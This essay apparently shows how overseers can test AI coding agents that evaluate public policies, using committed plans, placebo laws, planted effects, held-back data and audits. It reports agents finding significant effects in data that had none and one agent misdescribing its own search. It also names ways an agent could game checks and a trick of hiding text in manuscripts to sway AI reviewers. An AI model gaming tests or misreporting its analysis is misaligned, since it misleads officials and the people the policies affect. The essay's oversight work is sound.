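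It is safer to use cheap AI evaluations to choose which programs to study carefully. At 80% accuracy, they would flag 320 of the 400 bad programs and 120 of the 600 good ones, so 73% of the flagged programs would be bad. A government that could afford 100 careful studies would find about 73 bad programs if it chose from the flagged ones, compared with 40 if it chose at random. At 55% accuracy, it would find about 45, a gain that would hardly justify the screening.

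This arithmetic assumes that the errors are random, but selection bias is systematic. In a naive comparison, programs for people with poor prospects look worse than they are, as the job program did. An agent that made this mistake a thousand times would keep flagging programs for the poor and the sick, and a government that cut the flagged programs without further study would do the most harm to the people who needed help most.

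## Tests an overseer can run without redoing the analysis

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that coding agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, so an overseer needs tests that take much less work than a second evaluation. The overseer runs the first test before the agent has seen any outcomes and may run the last one years after the report.

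### Committing the plan

Before seeing any outcomes, the agent writes down the estimand, the comparison states, the dates, the controls, the standard errors and the result that would count as evidence that the law worked. The overseer then files the plan with a public registry that records the date. If the plan has to stay private for a while, the overseer can instead publish its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the file. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so anyone can later confirm that nobody has altered the plan.

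If the report follows a complete plan and the agent hadn't seen the outcomes, the agent can't have picked its specification to suit the results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, agree that fully specifying the analysis in advance removes this problem, but point out that doing so also gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. A plan that leaves the outcome or the sample open offers much weaker protection.

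The date on a plan proves when the plan existed, but not what the agent had already seen. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet. Governments often evaluate a law years after it took effect, when the data are public, so an agent could run the analysis, find a result and only then write the plan. The overseer can make this harder by cutting off internet access and withholding the outcome file until the plan is on record. Even then, the model may have read about the law's effects in training.

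An evaluator can also cheat by committing to many analysis plans and revealing only one. If a policy has no effect and the evaluator files the hashes of 20 independent plans, the chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A public registry with one numbered entry per evaluation prevents this better than a private hash.

### Rerunning the code on a clean computer

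An overseer can copy the raw data and code to a clean computer, delete any saved results, disconnect it from the internet and run everything with one command. A short program can then match each number in the report to a line of the output. If they all match, the agent didn't invent its results or copy them from an older draft.

An agent could pass this test with a script that prints "1,500". To catch this, the overseer can double every person's earnings in the raw file and rerun the script. An estimate of $1,500 with a standard error of $600 should become $3,000 with a standard error of $1,200. If the numbers don't change, the script isn't calculating them from the data. The overseer should start from the raw files because an agent could also have altered the cleaned ones.

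Reproducing a result doesn't show how the agent chose its analysis. Thomas and colleagues note that a result someone found by trying many prompts can still be reproduced, because the final prompt does produce it. The overseer would also need the discarded versions. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had an agent save every attempt in version control, so anyone with the original folder could recompute each logged result. The public archive contains only the logs and the final code, so outsiders can see what the agent tried but can't rerun all of it.

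### Assigning fake laws

A script can run without crashing and still report standard errors that are far too small. An overseer can check for this by applying the script to invented laws.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, estimated the effects of fake laws using survey data on the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. For each law, they randomly chose 25 of the 50 states and a starting year between 1985 and 1995, then ran the usual difference-in-differences regression. They repeated this at least 200 times. About 5% of the fake laws should have appeared to have an effect significant at the 5% level, but up to 45% did. These false effects averaged about 2% of wages, which is large enough to be newsworthy.

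Correlation over time caused the false positives. A state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next year too, so ten years of data from one state provide much less evidence than ten independent observations would. The usual standard error doesn't account for this. We would expect a false-positive rate of 45% if the true standard error were about 2.6 times the reported one. An estimate would then look significant whenever it was more than 1.96/2.6 = 0.75 true standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 45% of the time.

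When Bertrand and colleagues had the fake laws switch on and off at random from year to year, the rate fell to 5%. Real laws usually stay in force, so evaluators need a different solution. Clustering the standard errors by state, which allows for any pattern of correlation within a state, brought the rate down to 6.3% with 50 states, 8% with ten and 11.5% with six. Of the 65 published papers in their survey that could have had this problem, only five tried to correct for it.

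An overseer can run the same test on an agent's script as follows.

1. Freeze the script, so that nobody can adjust it during the test.
2. Remove the states that adopted the real law.
3. Randomly assign a fake law to some of the remaining states, with starting dates like those of the real law. Keep each state's history intact.
4. Run the script and record whether it finds a significant effect.
5. Repeat this 200 times. About 10 results should be significant, and anything from 4 to 16 is within the normal range of chance.

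If only one state adopted the law, clustering won't work, but the overseer can use the fake laws to test significance. The overseer assigns the fake law to each comparison state in turn and ranks the real estimate among the fake ones. If the real estimate is the largest of all 50 estimates, the p-value is 1/50, or 2%. Bertrand and colleagues report in the working-paper version that this method works well at any sample size.

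A pass means that ordinary ups and downs rarely produce a significant result. It doesn't rule out bias in the estimate for the real law, a problem that Bertrand and colleagues deliberately set aside. States don't adopt real laws at random, and a state might adopt one because its wages are already falling.

The overseer should draw the fake laws after freezing the script, because an agent that knew them in advance could adjust its standard errors until the script passed. Even then, a script that always reports "no significant effect" would pass.

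### Running the agent on data with no effect

The fake-law test checks the finished script, but an agent can write a sound script for an analysis it chose only because the result looked good. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome, then gave each dataset to an agent running GPT-6-Luna and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agent reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 usable cases. When the researchers ran its scripts on new data with no effect, the scripts gave a significant result only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, so a fake-law test would have found nothing wrong with them.

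Other models tested for the November 2026 paper were also unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of such datasets and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%. The prompt asks for a finding, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a narrow question about one outcome. But officials do ask for "the main finding", and an overseer can test an agent with the exact prompt the official used.

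One simple test is to run the agent many times on the real data and many times on data with all the relationships removed, then compare its answers. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), using GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets in April 2026. The agent rated its answer to a yes-or-no question from 0 to 100, in 100 runs of each kind per dataset. They concluded that a "yes" was poorly supported in six datasets, but in five of those the agent usually answered "no" anyway. In the sixth, on California schools, it leaned toward "yes" with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave when the relationships were removed.

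Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled each column separately to remove the relationships between columns. In data on a state law, this would also destroy the correlation over time that made the usual regression unreliable in the wage study. An overseer should instead assign fake laws to states and leave each state's data unchanged.

Gunsilius and colleagues go further and correct the agent's p-value for its search. Their method draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's finished script on each. It sorts the samples into those where the result looks at least as significant as the original and those where it doesn't. Fresh agents with the original prompt then analyze samples from both groups. If they choose the same analysis much more often when it looks good, the original p-value was too small. The correction is

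corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Here a₁ is how often fresh agents choose the original analysis in samples where its result looks favorable, and a₀ is how often they choose it in other samples. In one test, GPT-6-Luna reported that immigration reduced support for helping the unemployed, with p = 0.0123. Fresh agents chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable samples and 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value is about 0.03, which is still significant but weaker than the agent reported. In its log, the agent had described its other regressions as a "breadth check" that didn't influence its choice. Since the fresh agents' choices did vary with the results, an overseer shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its search.

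On the simulated trials, the corrected test gave false positives 5.1% of the time. It takes hundreds of agent runs. It also assumes that the official fixed the prompt before seeing any results, that the agent describes its analyses accurately, and that the agent chooses among them in much the same way when it has less data. An agent that could recognize the test might behave better during it. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when the documentation gave the wrong sample size, so the researchers corrected such details in every copy.

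### Planting a known effect

A script that never finds an effect passes the fake-law test, so the overseer also has to check whether it can find one that exists. After assigning a fake law to some states, the overseer raises the recorded wages there by, say, 2% from the law's starting date. Over 200 repetitions, the script's estimates should average about 2%, and about 190 of its 95% intervals should contain 2%. A count from 184 to 196 is within the normal range. CausalVerify's synthetic datasets also have known answers, but adding an effect to real data keeps the gaps, odd values and correlations that the script will have to handle.

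The test also shows how informative a null result is. Bertrand and colleagues planted a 2% effect in their wage data. With standard errors clustered by state, the regression found a significant effect only 26.8% of the time with 50 states and 13% of the time with 20. If an agent analyzed such data and reported that a law had "no significant effect", the official would learn very little about whether the law raised wages by 2%.

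The planted effect should resemble what the law might do. Bertrand and colleagues added the same effect everywhere, which wouldn't expose the forbidden comparisons that gave −0.5 in the two-state example. So the overseer should also plant an effect that grows over time, in states that adopt the fake law in different years. It is best to plant the effect in the raw files, so that the test also covers the cleaning script. If the script drops everyone with zero earnings, for example, the overseer can move some people from zero earnings into work and see whether the estimate changes.

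An overseer can also plant an effect to test which finding an agent chooses to report. In another simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues had the program raise employment by 6.2 percentage points. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in all 99 usable datasets, but in 12 of them it had chosen an outcome that the program didn't affect. Their corrected test, which lets the agent explore and adjusts for it afterward, detected the effect less often than a test of employment chosen in advance (49.5% versus 78.8% of the time).

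Planting an effect in the data can't reveal bias in the original estimate. If the true effect is τ and the bias is b, the script's estimate is τ + b. When the overseer adds an effect of δ to the same state's data, the estimate becomes τ + b + δ, a rise of exactly δ however large b is. To prevent cheating, the overseer should keep the size, direction and date of the planted effect secret.

### Holding back data

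Sometimes an official wants the agent to explore, because nobody knows in advance which outcomes or groups matter. The overseer can then give the agent part of the data and keep the rest for a single test at the end.

Shin tested a version of this on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, looked for the best way to combine the forecasts of 23 professional forecasters. It worked with four files: instructions, a script it could edit, a scoring file that was off limits, and a log of every attempt and its score. Shin ran three separate searches, with 661 attempts in all, on data up to 2016. He assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and then scored each final method on them. The table gives each method's forecast error as a share of the error from a simple average of the forecasts.

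| Search | Data the agent used | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods beat the simple average on the data the agent had used, but the third did worse than the average on later data. The second method's reduction in error shrank from almost half to 19%. With just 36 quarters, neither the first nor the second method's gain on the later data was statistically significant. Whether the third method beat the average also depended on the version of the data. When Shin reran it on a dataset rebuilt with newer growth figures, its score on the later data improved to 0.962.

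The log was also useful because it showed that the agent drifted toward other methods when progress slowed, even though it had been told not to combine them with the assigned method. A file that the agent can't edit restricts it much more firmly than an instruction in a prompt.

For a law, the overseer could hold back half of the counties and run the agent's final script on them. If the effect came from a lucky choice of specification, it will probably shrink or disappear in those counties. The estimate will be less precise, with a standard error about 41% larger than one from all the counties. The overseer must run the script on the held-back data only once, because an agent that can revise its script after each score will fit those data too.

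Held-back data can't expose a bias present in both halves of the data. If the state chose counties for a program because their economies were already recovering, the held-back counties will show the same false benefit. A model may also have memorized events from the held-back period, as Shin acknowledges.

The choice of score also matters because nobody ever observes a law's true effect, whereas a forecast can be checked against the eventual outcome. Shin warns that using p-values to score attempts would amount to automated p-hacking. It is safer to score how well a script predicts outcomes in places that never had the law.

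### Waiting for the next model

When a language model produces the data, for example by coding caseworkers' notes, an evaluator can try different prompts until the codes give the result they want. Thomas and colleagues propose that the evaluator register in advance the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. The official result comes from the first eligible model released afterward. The evaluator can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register. In their study, the average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

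The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. In one task, the models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, they judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, when the later day was no more likely to be lower in calories. A combination counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day at least 53% of the time. Switching to the next model stopped 17 of 23 successful hacks for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered test with Grok 4.20, released in March 2026, the switch stopped 6 of 7. After switching, the researchers still detected real effects they had planted in the diaries about as often as when they reused the same model.

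The diary results are less impressive than they look, because with only 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% almost a third of the time. Many of the "hacks" may have been luck, which wouldn't recur with a new model. A prompt that strongly pushes every model toward one answer could be much harder to stop.

The method also doesn't prevent an evaluator from searching ordinary records for a favorable regression. If an evaluator has already found such a regression in the state's earnings data, a new model that runs the same regression will get the same answer. An evaluator could also register an eligibility rule vague enough to let them skip an inconvenient model, so the rule has to be clear enough for an outsider to apply.

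### Comparing old estimates with later trials

None of these tests can measure the bias from a missing confounder, but comparing the estimate with a randomized trial of the same program can. LaLonde made this comparison for one program. A government that uses agents regularly could build a longer record by saving every estimate when the agent makes it and comparing it with any trial results reported later.

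Suppose an agent estimates that a job program raised earnings by $1,500, with a standard error of $600. A later trial finds $600, with a standard error of $500. The gap is $900, but sampling noise alone would give a typical gap of √(600² + 500²), or about $780, so this one comparison says little. Now suppose that over 20 such pairs the typical gap, measured as a root mean square, is $1,200. Sampling noise still accounts for $780 of it. The remainder is

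√(1,200² − 780²) ≈ $910

The overseer can add this to the uncertainty of the next report. A standard error of $600 then becomes √(600² + 910²), or about $1,090, and the 95% interval around $1,500 widens from $300–$2,700 to about −$700 to $3,700. Without such a record, the overseer has to guess how far off the design might be.

The $910 may overstate the bias, because the trial and the estimate often cover different people in different years. The record also covers only programs that somebody could randomize, which leaves out most statewide laws. An evaluator could make its record look better by omitting pairs in which its estimate was far from the trial's result, so the overseer should log every estimate from the start. Each estimate must also come from a model whose training data end before the trial's results became public.

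### How many evaluations to audit

An overseer who receives hundreds of evaluations can have experts check a random sample in depth. The experts should agree beforehand on what counts as a serious error, such as one that would change the recommendation.

Suppose they check 60 and find no serious errors. If 5% of all the evaluations had one, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The overseer can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 5%. In general, with no errors in n audits, the upper limit is

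1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an overseer audits 60 randomly chosen analyses and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is about 5%. With only 20 clean audits the limit is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. A single serious error among the 60 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

An overseer can catch an unreliable agent by checking a small sample of its work. In the first part of CausalVerify, 15.5% of the scripts that ran failed to give a correct estimate. If the same share of a government's evaluations were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 97% of the time (1 − 0.845²⁰).

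These figures assume that the experts find every serious error. If they find only 70% of them, the limit from 60 clean audits rises from 5% to about 7%. Thorough audits are also slow: the teams in the *Nature* project spent an average of 13 working days on each article, and at that pace one team would need about three years for 60 audits. The overseer should pick the sample after the evaluations are finished, because an evaluator who knew which ones the experts would check could take more care over those.

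The limit applies to the next policy only if its evaluation could just as well have been in the sample. That requires the same agent, similar instructions, and a similar kind of policy and data. Suppose 55 of the 60 audited evaluations were of job programs that used lotteries, and five were of statewide laws. For a new statewide law, the overseer has only five relevant audits, all clean, which are consistent with an error rate of up to 45%.

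Changing the model also weakens the evidence from earlier audits. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao's experiment, in which agents with opposite views on immigration reported opposite results. The gap appeared again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. That was an improvement, but GPT-6-Luna also reported effects in 97 of 99 datasets that had none. An overseer should therefore repeat at least some of the audits after every change of model.

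### One law through every test

Suppose a state passes a law that requires large employers to post work schedules two weeks in advance, starting in January 2023. An official asks an agent whether the law raised the earnings of hourly workers. The agent compares the state with 39 others without such a law and reports that earnings rose by 3%.

On the same day, the state raised its minimum wage. This alone increased hourly workers' average earnings by 3%, and the scheduling law had no effect. Neither the official nor the agent had considered the minimum wage.

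| Test | Result | Why it misses the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Committed plan | The report follows the plan exactly | The plan didn't mention other new laws |
| Clean rerun | Every number matches | The code correctly computes the change in earnings |
| Fake laws | The largest of 39 fake effects is 2.4%, so p = 1/40 = 2.5% | None of the other states raised its minimum wage, so this one stands out |
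| Planted effect | Adding 2% moves the estimate from 3% to 5% | The planted effect is added to the existing bias |
| Held-back data | The estimate for 2025 is 2.8% | The higher minimum wage is still in force |
| Track record | Twenty earlier estimates were close to later trials | Those were job programs, with no other reform at the same time |

Only this state had the increase, so the imbalance in the omitted-variable formula is 1 and the bias is the whole 3%. With a sensitivity analysis, the overseer would learn how strong a hidden confounder had to be to account for the result, but not that this one existed.

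Sixty clean audits wouldn't help either if the auditors ran only these tests, because they would have passed this evaluation too.

The overseer can also check earnings at small employers, which the scheduling law exempts but the minimum wage covers. If those earnings also rose by 3%, the scheduling law is unlikely to be the reason. This check works only because the two laws cover different workers. If the minimum wage increase had also applied only to large employers, earnings at small ones would have stayed flat, and the false 3% effect would have looked even more convincing. The overseer would then have to find out what else changed in the state that January.

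## Review by other models and by people

Judging whether an identifying assumption is plausible takes some knowledge of statistics and a lot of knowledge about the place, and few reviewers have both. Someone in the state's labor department would probably spot the flaw in the scheduling-law report at once, because they would remember that the minimum wage rose on the same day. An excellent econometrician from another country might miss it if given only the report and its code.

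A language model's training text covers more states and programs than any person has read about. A model with web access could probably find the minimum wage increase if an overseer asked what else changed for the state's hourly workers in January 2023. But researchers have mostly tested two other skills, rating papers as experts would and finding planted errors.

### Rating papers

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, January 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 30 economics papers. Nine each came from top, mid-ranked and low-ranked journals, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other three in the style of a top journal. The researchers varied the author names and universities to make 9,030 versions, and GPT-4o mini rated each one three times.

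One rating scored, from 0 to 10, whether a top journal's editor should send the paper to referees. Papers from mid-ranked journals scored 3.84 points higher than those from low-ranked journals, and papers from top journals scored 3.99 points higher. The gap between top and mid-ranked journals was only 0.15 points, less than the 0.21 points a paper gained when its authors seemed to work at Harvard. The AI-written papers scored about as well as those from top journals. An overseer can remove the names before a review, but a polished style is harder to remove, and agents write polished reports whether or not their comparisons make sense.

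A newer model, GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, came closer to expert judgment. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared its ratings of 45 papers with those of experts on the same seven criteria. The experts were paid by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of economics and social science working papers.

The experts often disagreed with each other. The rank correlation between two experts' overall ratings was 0.43, where 1 means they put the papers in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated. GPT-5 Pro's ratings matched a single expert's about as closely as another expert's did, with a correlation of 0.44. This figure is adjusted down from 0.52, which compared the model with an average of experts, because an average is less noisy than one expert's ratings.

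Ordinary correlation, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are, is less favorable to the model. It is 0.57 between experts and 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. The model rated papers 6.4 percentile points too high on average, and its ratings of very good and very bad papers were too close to the middle. A government looking for its worst evaluations needs very low scores, which the model tended not to give.

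A model's rating can also be manipulated. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite research in which invisible text in a manuscript raised the scores models gave it. An evaluator with a stake in the result could hide such text in a report, so an overseer should convert the report to plain text and read it before giving it to a model.

### Finding planted errors

A list of specific mistakes would be more useful to an overseer than a score. Researchers test how well models catch mistakes by inserting known errors into papers and counting how many the models report.

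*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some were mistakes in statistics or causal reasoning, and others were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the authors calculated the main outcome. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed study designs and altered formulas in papers from eight fields, including econometrics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers.

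| Papers | Best reviewer | Tested by | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in psychology | GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 71% |
| 24 in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 71.6% |
| 15 in astrophysics | Skepthical | November 2026 | 70.6% |
| 15 in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | November 2026 | 81.1% |

OpenAIReview is open-source software that has a model check a paper passage by passage. Skepthical combines models from three companies with tools that run code and fetch cited papers.

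OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the flaws in study design and analysis, such as reversed causality, and 47% of the altered formulas and other small mathematical edits. This is encouraging for policy evaluation, where design flaws usually do more damage than small mathematical errors. But another language model wrote the errors, and they may be the kind that models easily detect.

Deletions were the hardest to catch. Every system missed seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system pointed out that some might be unreported. An overseer has to ask whether each agent left anything out, since the agent may have tried 100 specifications and reported one.

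GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, about 51 per paper, in catching 71 planted errors. Litvak didn't check the other comments, some of which may describe real problems in the original papers. At five minutes per comment, an official would need more than four hours to check the comments on one paper, although the model's review cost only 30 cents. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems, but relied largely on other language models to decide which comments were false. When Nguyen and colleagues opened OpenAIReview to the public, users voted down 283 comments. A language model classified 38.5% of those as describing a problem that didn't exist and 17% as trivial.

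### Judging the comparison itself

A system called ARGUS reviews the assumptions behind difference-in-differences studies. It assesses 11 requirements separately, including parallel trends, no spillovers between places, and no other policies introduced at the same time. For each requirement, it searches the paper for relevant passages and rates the risk as low, medium or high. If it finds no relevant passage, it gives no rating.

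In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested ARGUS on a short fictional study that reported good evidence on all 11 points. They planted one flaw at a time, and ARGUS, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, flagged 8 of the 11 flaws. The three it missed were all deletions. GPT-4o caught all 11 when it read the whole text once for each requirement, so a fixed checklist may be a good remedy for the failure to report missing information in Litvak's test.

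A larger set included 22 flaws that the researchers had written into the text. With Claude Opus 4.8, ARGUS flagged all 22, but in 18 of those cases it also flagged the same point in the sound version of the study. Suppose half of all studies have a given flaw. A warning from Opus 4.8 then raises the probability of the flaw from 50% to only

1 / (1 + 0.82) = 55%

GPT-4o caught 89% of these flaws and raised a false alarm in 9% of cases without one, so its warning would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 0.89/(0.89 + 0.09), or 91%. Its warnings were far more informative than those of the newer Opus 4.8. However, all of these results come from variations on a single short text, and Opus 4.8 might do better with other instructions.

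ARGUS did poorly on real papers. Two people rated five published studies on the same 11 points and then settled their differences. ARGUS, again with GPT-4o, gave no rating on 22 of the 55 points, although both people had found relevant evidence for 19 of them. Of its 33 ratings, 8 matched the people's and the other 25 were more severe. Rating all 33 points "medium" would have produced 26 matches.

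Even a perfect version of ARGUS would only determine whether a paper reports enough evidence for its assumptions, not whether they are true. It could still be useful. For example, if the scheduling-law report didn't mention other new policies, the question about them would give the overseer a reason to call the labor department.

### Why a second model may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But if the misses have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

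p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%, three times as high.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may hardly help. If, for example, no model could detect 11.1% of the errors and each model independently missed 10% of the rest, two models would both miss about 12% of all errors. A third model would reduce the share that all of them miss to 11.2%, and no number of models could bring it below 11.1%. Adding an official to the two models instead would reduce it from 12% to 6%, even if the official caught only half of the errors, as long as the official's misses were unrelated to the models'.

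The planted-error tests show a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six models from different companies, which each caught between 33% and 71.6% of the errors. All six missed the same 16.7% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, that figure would have been below 1%. The test itself may explain part of this overlap, because only 33 of 40 planted errors checked in an audit were clearly errors.

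Models share blind spots partly because companies train them on much of the same text and reward similar answers. If most published papers use a faulty method without comment, several models may learn to accept it. Some errors are also hard for anyone to detect. Reviewers who read the same report all lack the information it leaves out, however differently they were trained. For example, the scheduling-law report doesn't mention that the minimum wage rose, so no reviewer could learn this from it.

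Giving the second reviewer different information therefore helps. In the astrophysics test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of numerical errors when it could only read the paper and 91% when it could also run code. Skepthical, which has to fetch the cited papers, caught 47% of citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. It didn't have this lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because that literature was already in the other models' training data. For a policy evaluation, the second reviewer could be given the raw data, the text of the law or the program's old application forms.

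People also notice different things than models do. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. The human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its scope and originality.

### Teams of people and models

The largest experiment on combining people and AI began before coding agents were common. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human guidance. Every team tried to reproduce a published social science result, find coding errors and propose robustness checks.

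Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced similar shares of the results (94% and 91%), while AI-led teams did worse. The teams differed more in the errors they found. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, the 2025 version of the paper, reports that human-only teams found 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams. AI-led teams were also 25 percentage points less likely to propose good robustness checks and 33 points less likely to carry them out.

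The gap in reproduction has probably closed since then, judging by Claude Code's results on SocSci-Repro-Bench. But those results don't show whether current agents find as many major errors as people do.

Surprisingly, teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than teams without it. Since the researchers assigned the teams at random, access to ChatGPT probably caused the difference. Perhaps the teams spent their time managing the chatbot, or trusted its answers and looked less closely at the code. Today's models may distract people less, but as a simple precaution, an overseer can have human reviewers write down their concerns before they see the model's review.

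People and models may work better together when each does a different job. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tentatively suggests that a competent person using a model such as ChatGPT Pro would check the logic of a theory paper better than a typical referee, who often doesn't read the proofs. The person knows the subject and decides what to doubt, while the model checks the algebra and looks for counterexamples. In a policy evaluation, the person could ask how people got into the program while the model checks the code.

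### Who will do the reviewing

Human reviewers were already scarce, and AI is adding to their work. In September 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham ran economics papers through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing (*How do we know if writing is AI?*, 2026). It flagged at least one passage of about 300 words in almost half of the papers on the preprint site arXiv and in about a quarter of the working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, up from almost none in 2022. A paper can contain AI-written prose without any AI-run analysis, so these figures don't measure how many evaluations agents ran. Later that month, Goldsmith-Pinkham reported that the number of working papers was also growing substantially, after finding little sign of a boom in June (*AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, 2026).

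In Anthropic's survey of social scientists, 39% of the economists used coding agents at least weekly. Over six months, users had posted about half a working paper more than similar colleagues, but hadn't submitted more papers to journals. The respondents had volunteered for a study of AI tools, so the share of users is probably too high. If the pattern holds, much of the extra research will reach officials as working papers that no referee has read.

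Journals have responded with rules on disclosure and responsibility. AEJ: Economic Policy's *Editorial Policy* bars listing AI as an author, requires authors to describe how they used it, and makes them solely accountable for its output. Before the journal publishes a paper, a data editor checks that the data and code meet its standards, and authors must have registered any field experiments. The American Economic Review requires referees to read papers carefully themselves and to disclose any use of AI.

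Other journals' rules are harder to find. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that 34 of the top 50 economics journals had only their publisher's AI policy, and four had no public policy. He also asks what decision a disclosure is meant to inform. The prompt and the number of specifications tried would help an official much more than a statement that "AI assisted with the analysis."

The American Economic Association's *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* (2026) announced in August that the association's journals will use an AI reviewer, Refine, to look for technical mistakes in papers that editors are seriously considering, but not to judge a paper's importance or screen submissions in bulk. Those limits seem sensible. In Litvak's test in June, Refine caught 57 of the 100 errors and cost about $50 per paper. It was among the best systems at finding statistical errors but among the worst at finding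 errors in causal inference.

Official evidence standards address causal inference more directly. The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to rate studies of school programs, reserves its top rating mainly for sound randomized trials. A study that compares nonrandomized groups can earn a lower rating only if the groups started within 0.25 standard deviations of each other on every important characteristic. If the fictional job program's trainees earned $4,500 less than other people before the training, the gap would be 0.3 standard deviations, and the naive comparison would fail.

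The Clearinghouse also rejects studies in which only one school or district received the program, because nobody can separate the program's effect from everything else that happened there. The same rule would have excluded the scheduling-law report, which relied on a single state. But it would also exclude sound evaluations of almost any law that only one state has passed, so a government might prefer to review such studies more closely rather than reject them.

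The UK's new guidance relies more on the judgment of human evaluators. This is hard to enforce because a busy person can approve a report without reading it closely.

### Matching the review to the decision

A government can't give every evaluation weeks of expert attention. A review is worth its cost when

cost of review < chance of a serious error × chance the review finds it × cost of the wrong decision

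Suppose 10% of evaluations contain an error that would reverse the decision. A thorough expert review costs $30,000 and finds 60% of these errors, so it is worth doing if a wrong decision would cost more than 30,000/(0.1 × 0.6) = $500,000. A model's review might cost $300, mostly for the time an official spends sorting its comments, and find 50% of the errors. It would be worth doing if a wrong decision would cost more than $6,000.

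Decisions that are hard to reverse deserve more review because a mistake lasts longer. If a wrong decision costs $200,000 a year and the government can correct it after a year, the $30,000 expert review isn't worth its cost. If the decision closes a program and its staff leave for other jobs, reversing it might take five years. The mistake would then cost $1 million, and the review would easily pay for itself.

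A government could arrange its reviews like this:

| Decision | Review |
|---|---|
| Extend a small pilot for a year | A model works through a fixed checklist, and an official reads its main objections |
| Renew a statewide program | The same, plus a second company's model with the raw data and code, and someone who has worked in the program |
| Close a program or pass a permanent law | Independent economists and local experts, and a trial or gradual rollout first if possible |

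Critics can reasonably object that this leaves many small errors unexamined. Suppose a government makes 2,000 small decisions a year, 10% of them are wrong, and each mistake costs $20,000. The total loss is $4 million, as much as eight mistakes of $500,000 each. But thoroughly reviewing all 2,000 decisions would cost $60 million, so the government would do better to accept some mistakes and use random audits to estimate how many there are.

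The objection is stronger when the small errors have a common cause. If one agent produces all 2,000 evaluations and always makes programs for poor people look worse than they are, its mistakes won't cancel out. The government should then add up the stakes of every decision that relies on that agent and review the agent's instructions and code as carefully as it would a single large evaluation. A $30,000 review with only a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw behind a quarter of the $4 million loss would save $100,000 a year on average. The government should also add up the stakes when an agency splits one large program into fifty small ones, since the agency could otherwise keep each one below the threshold for expert review.
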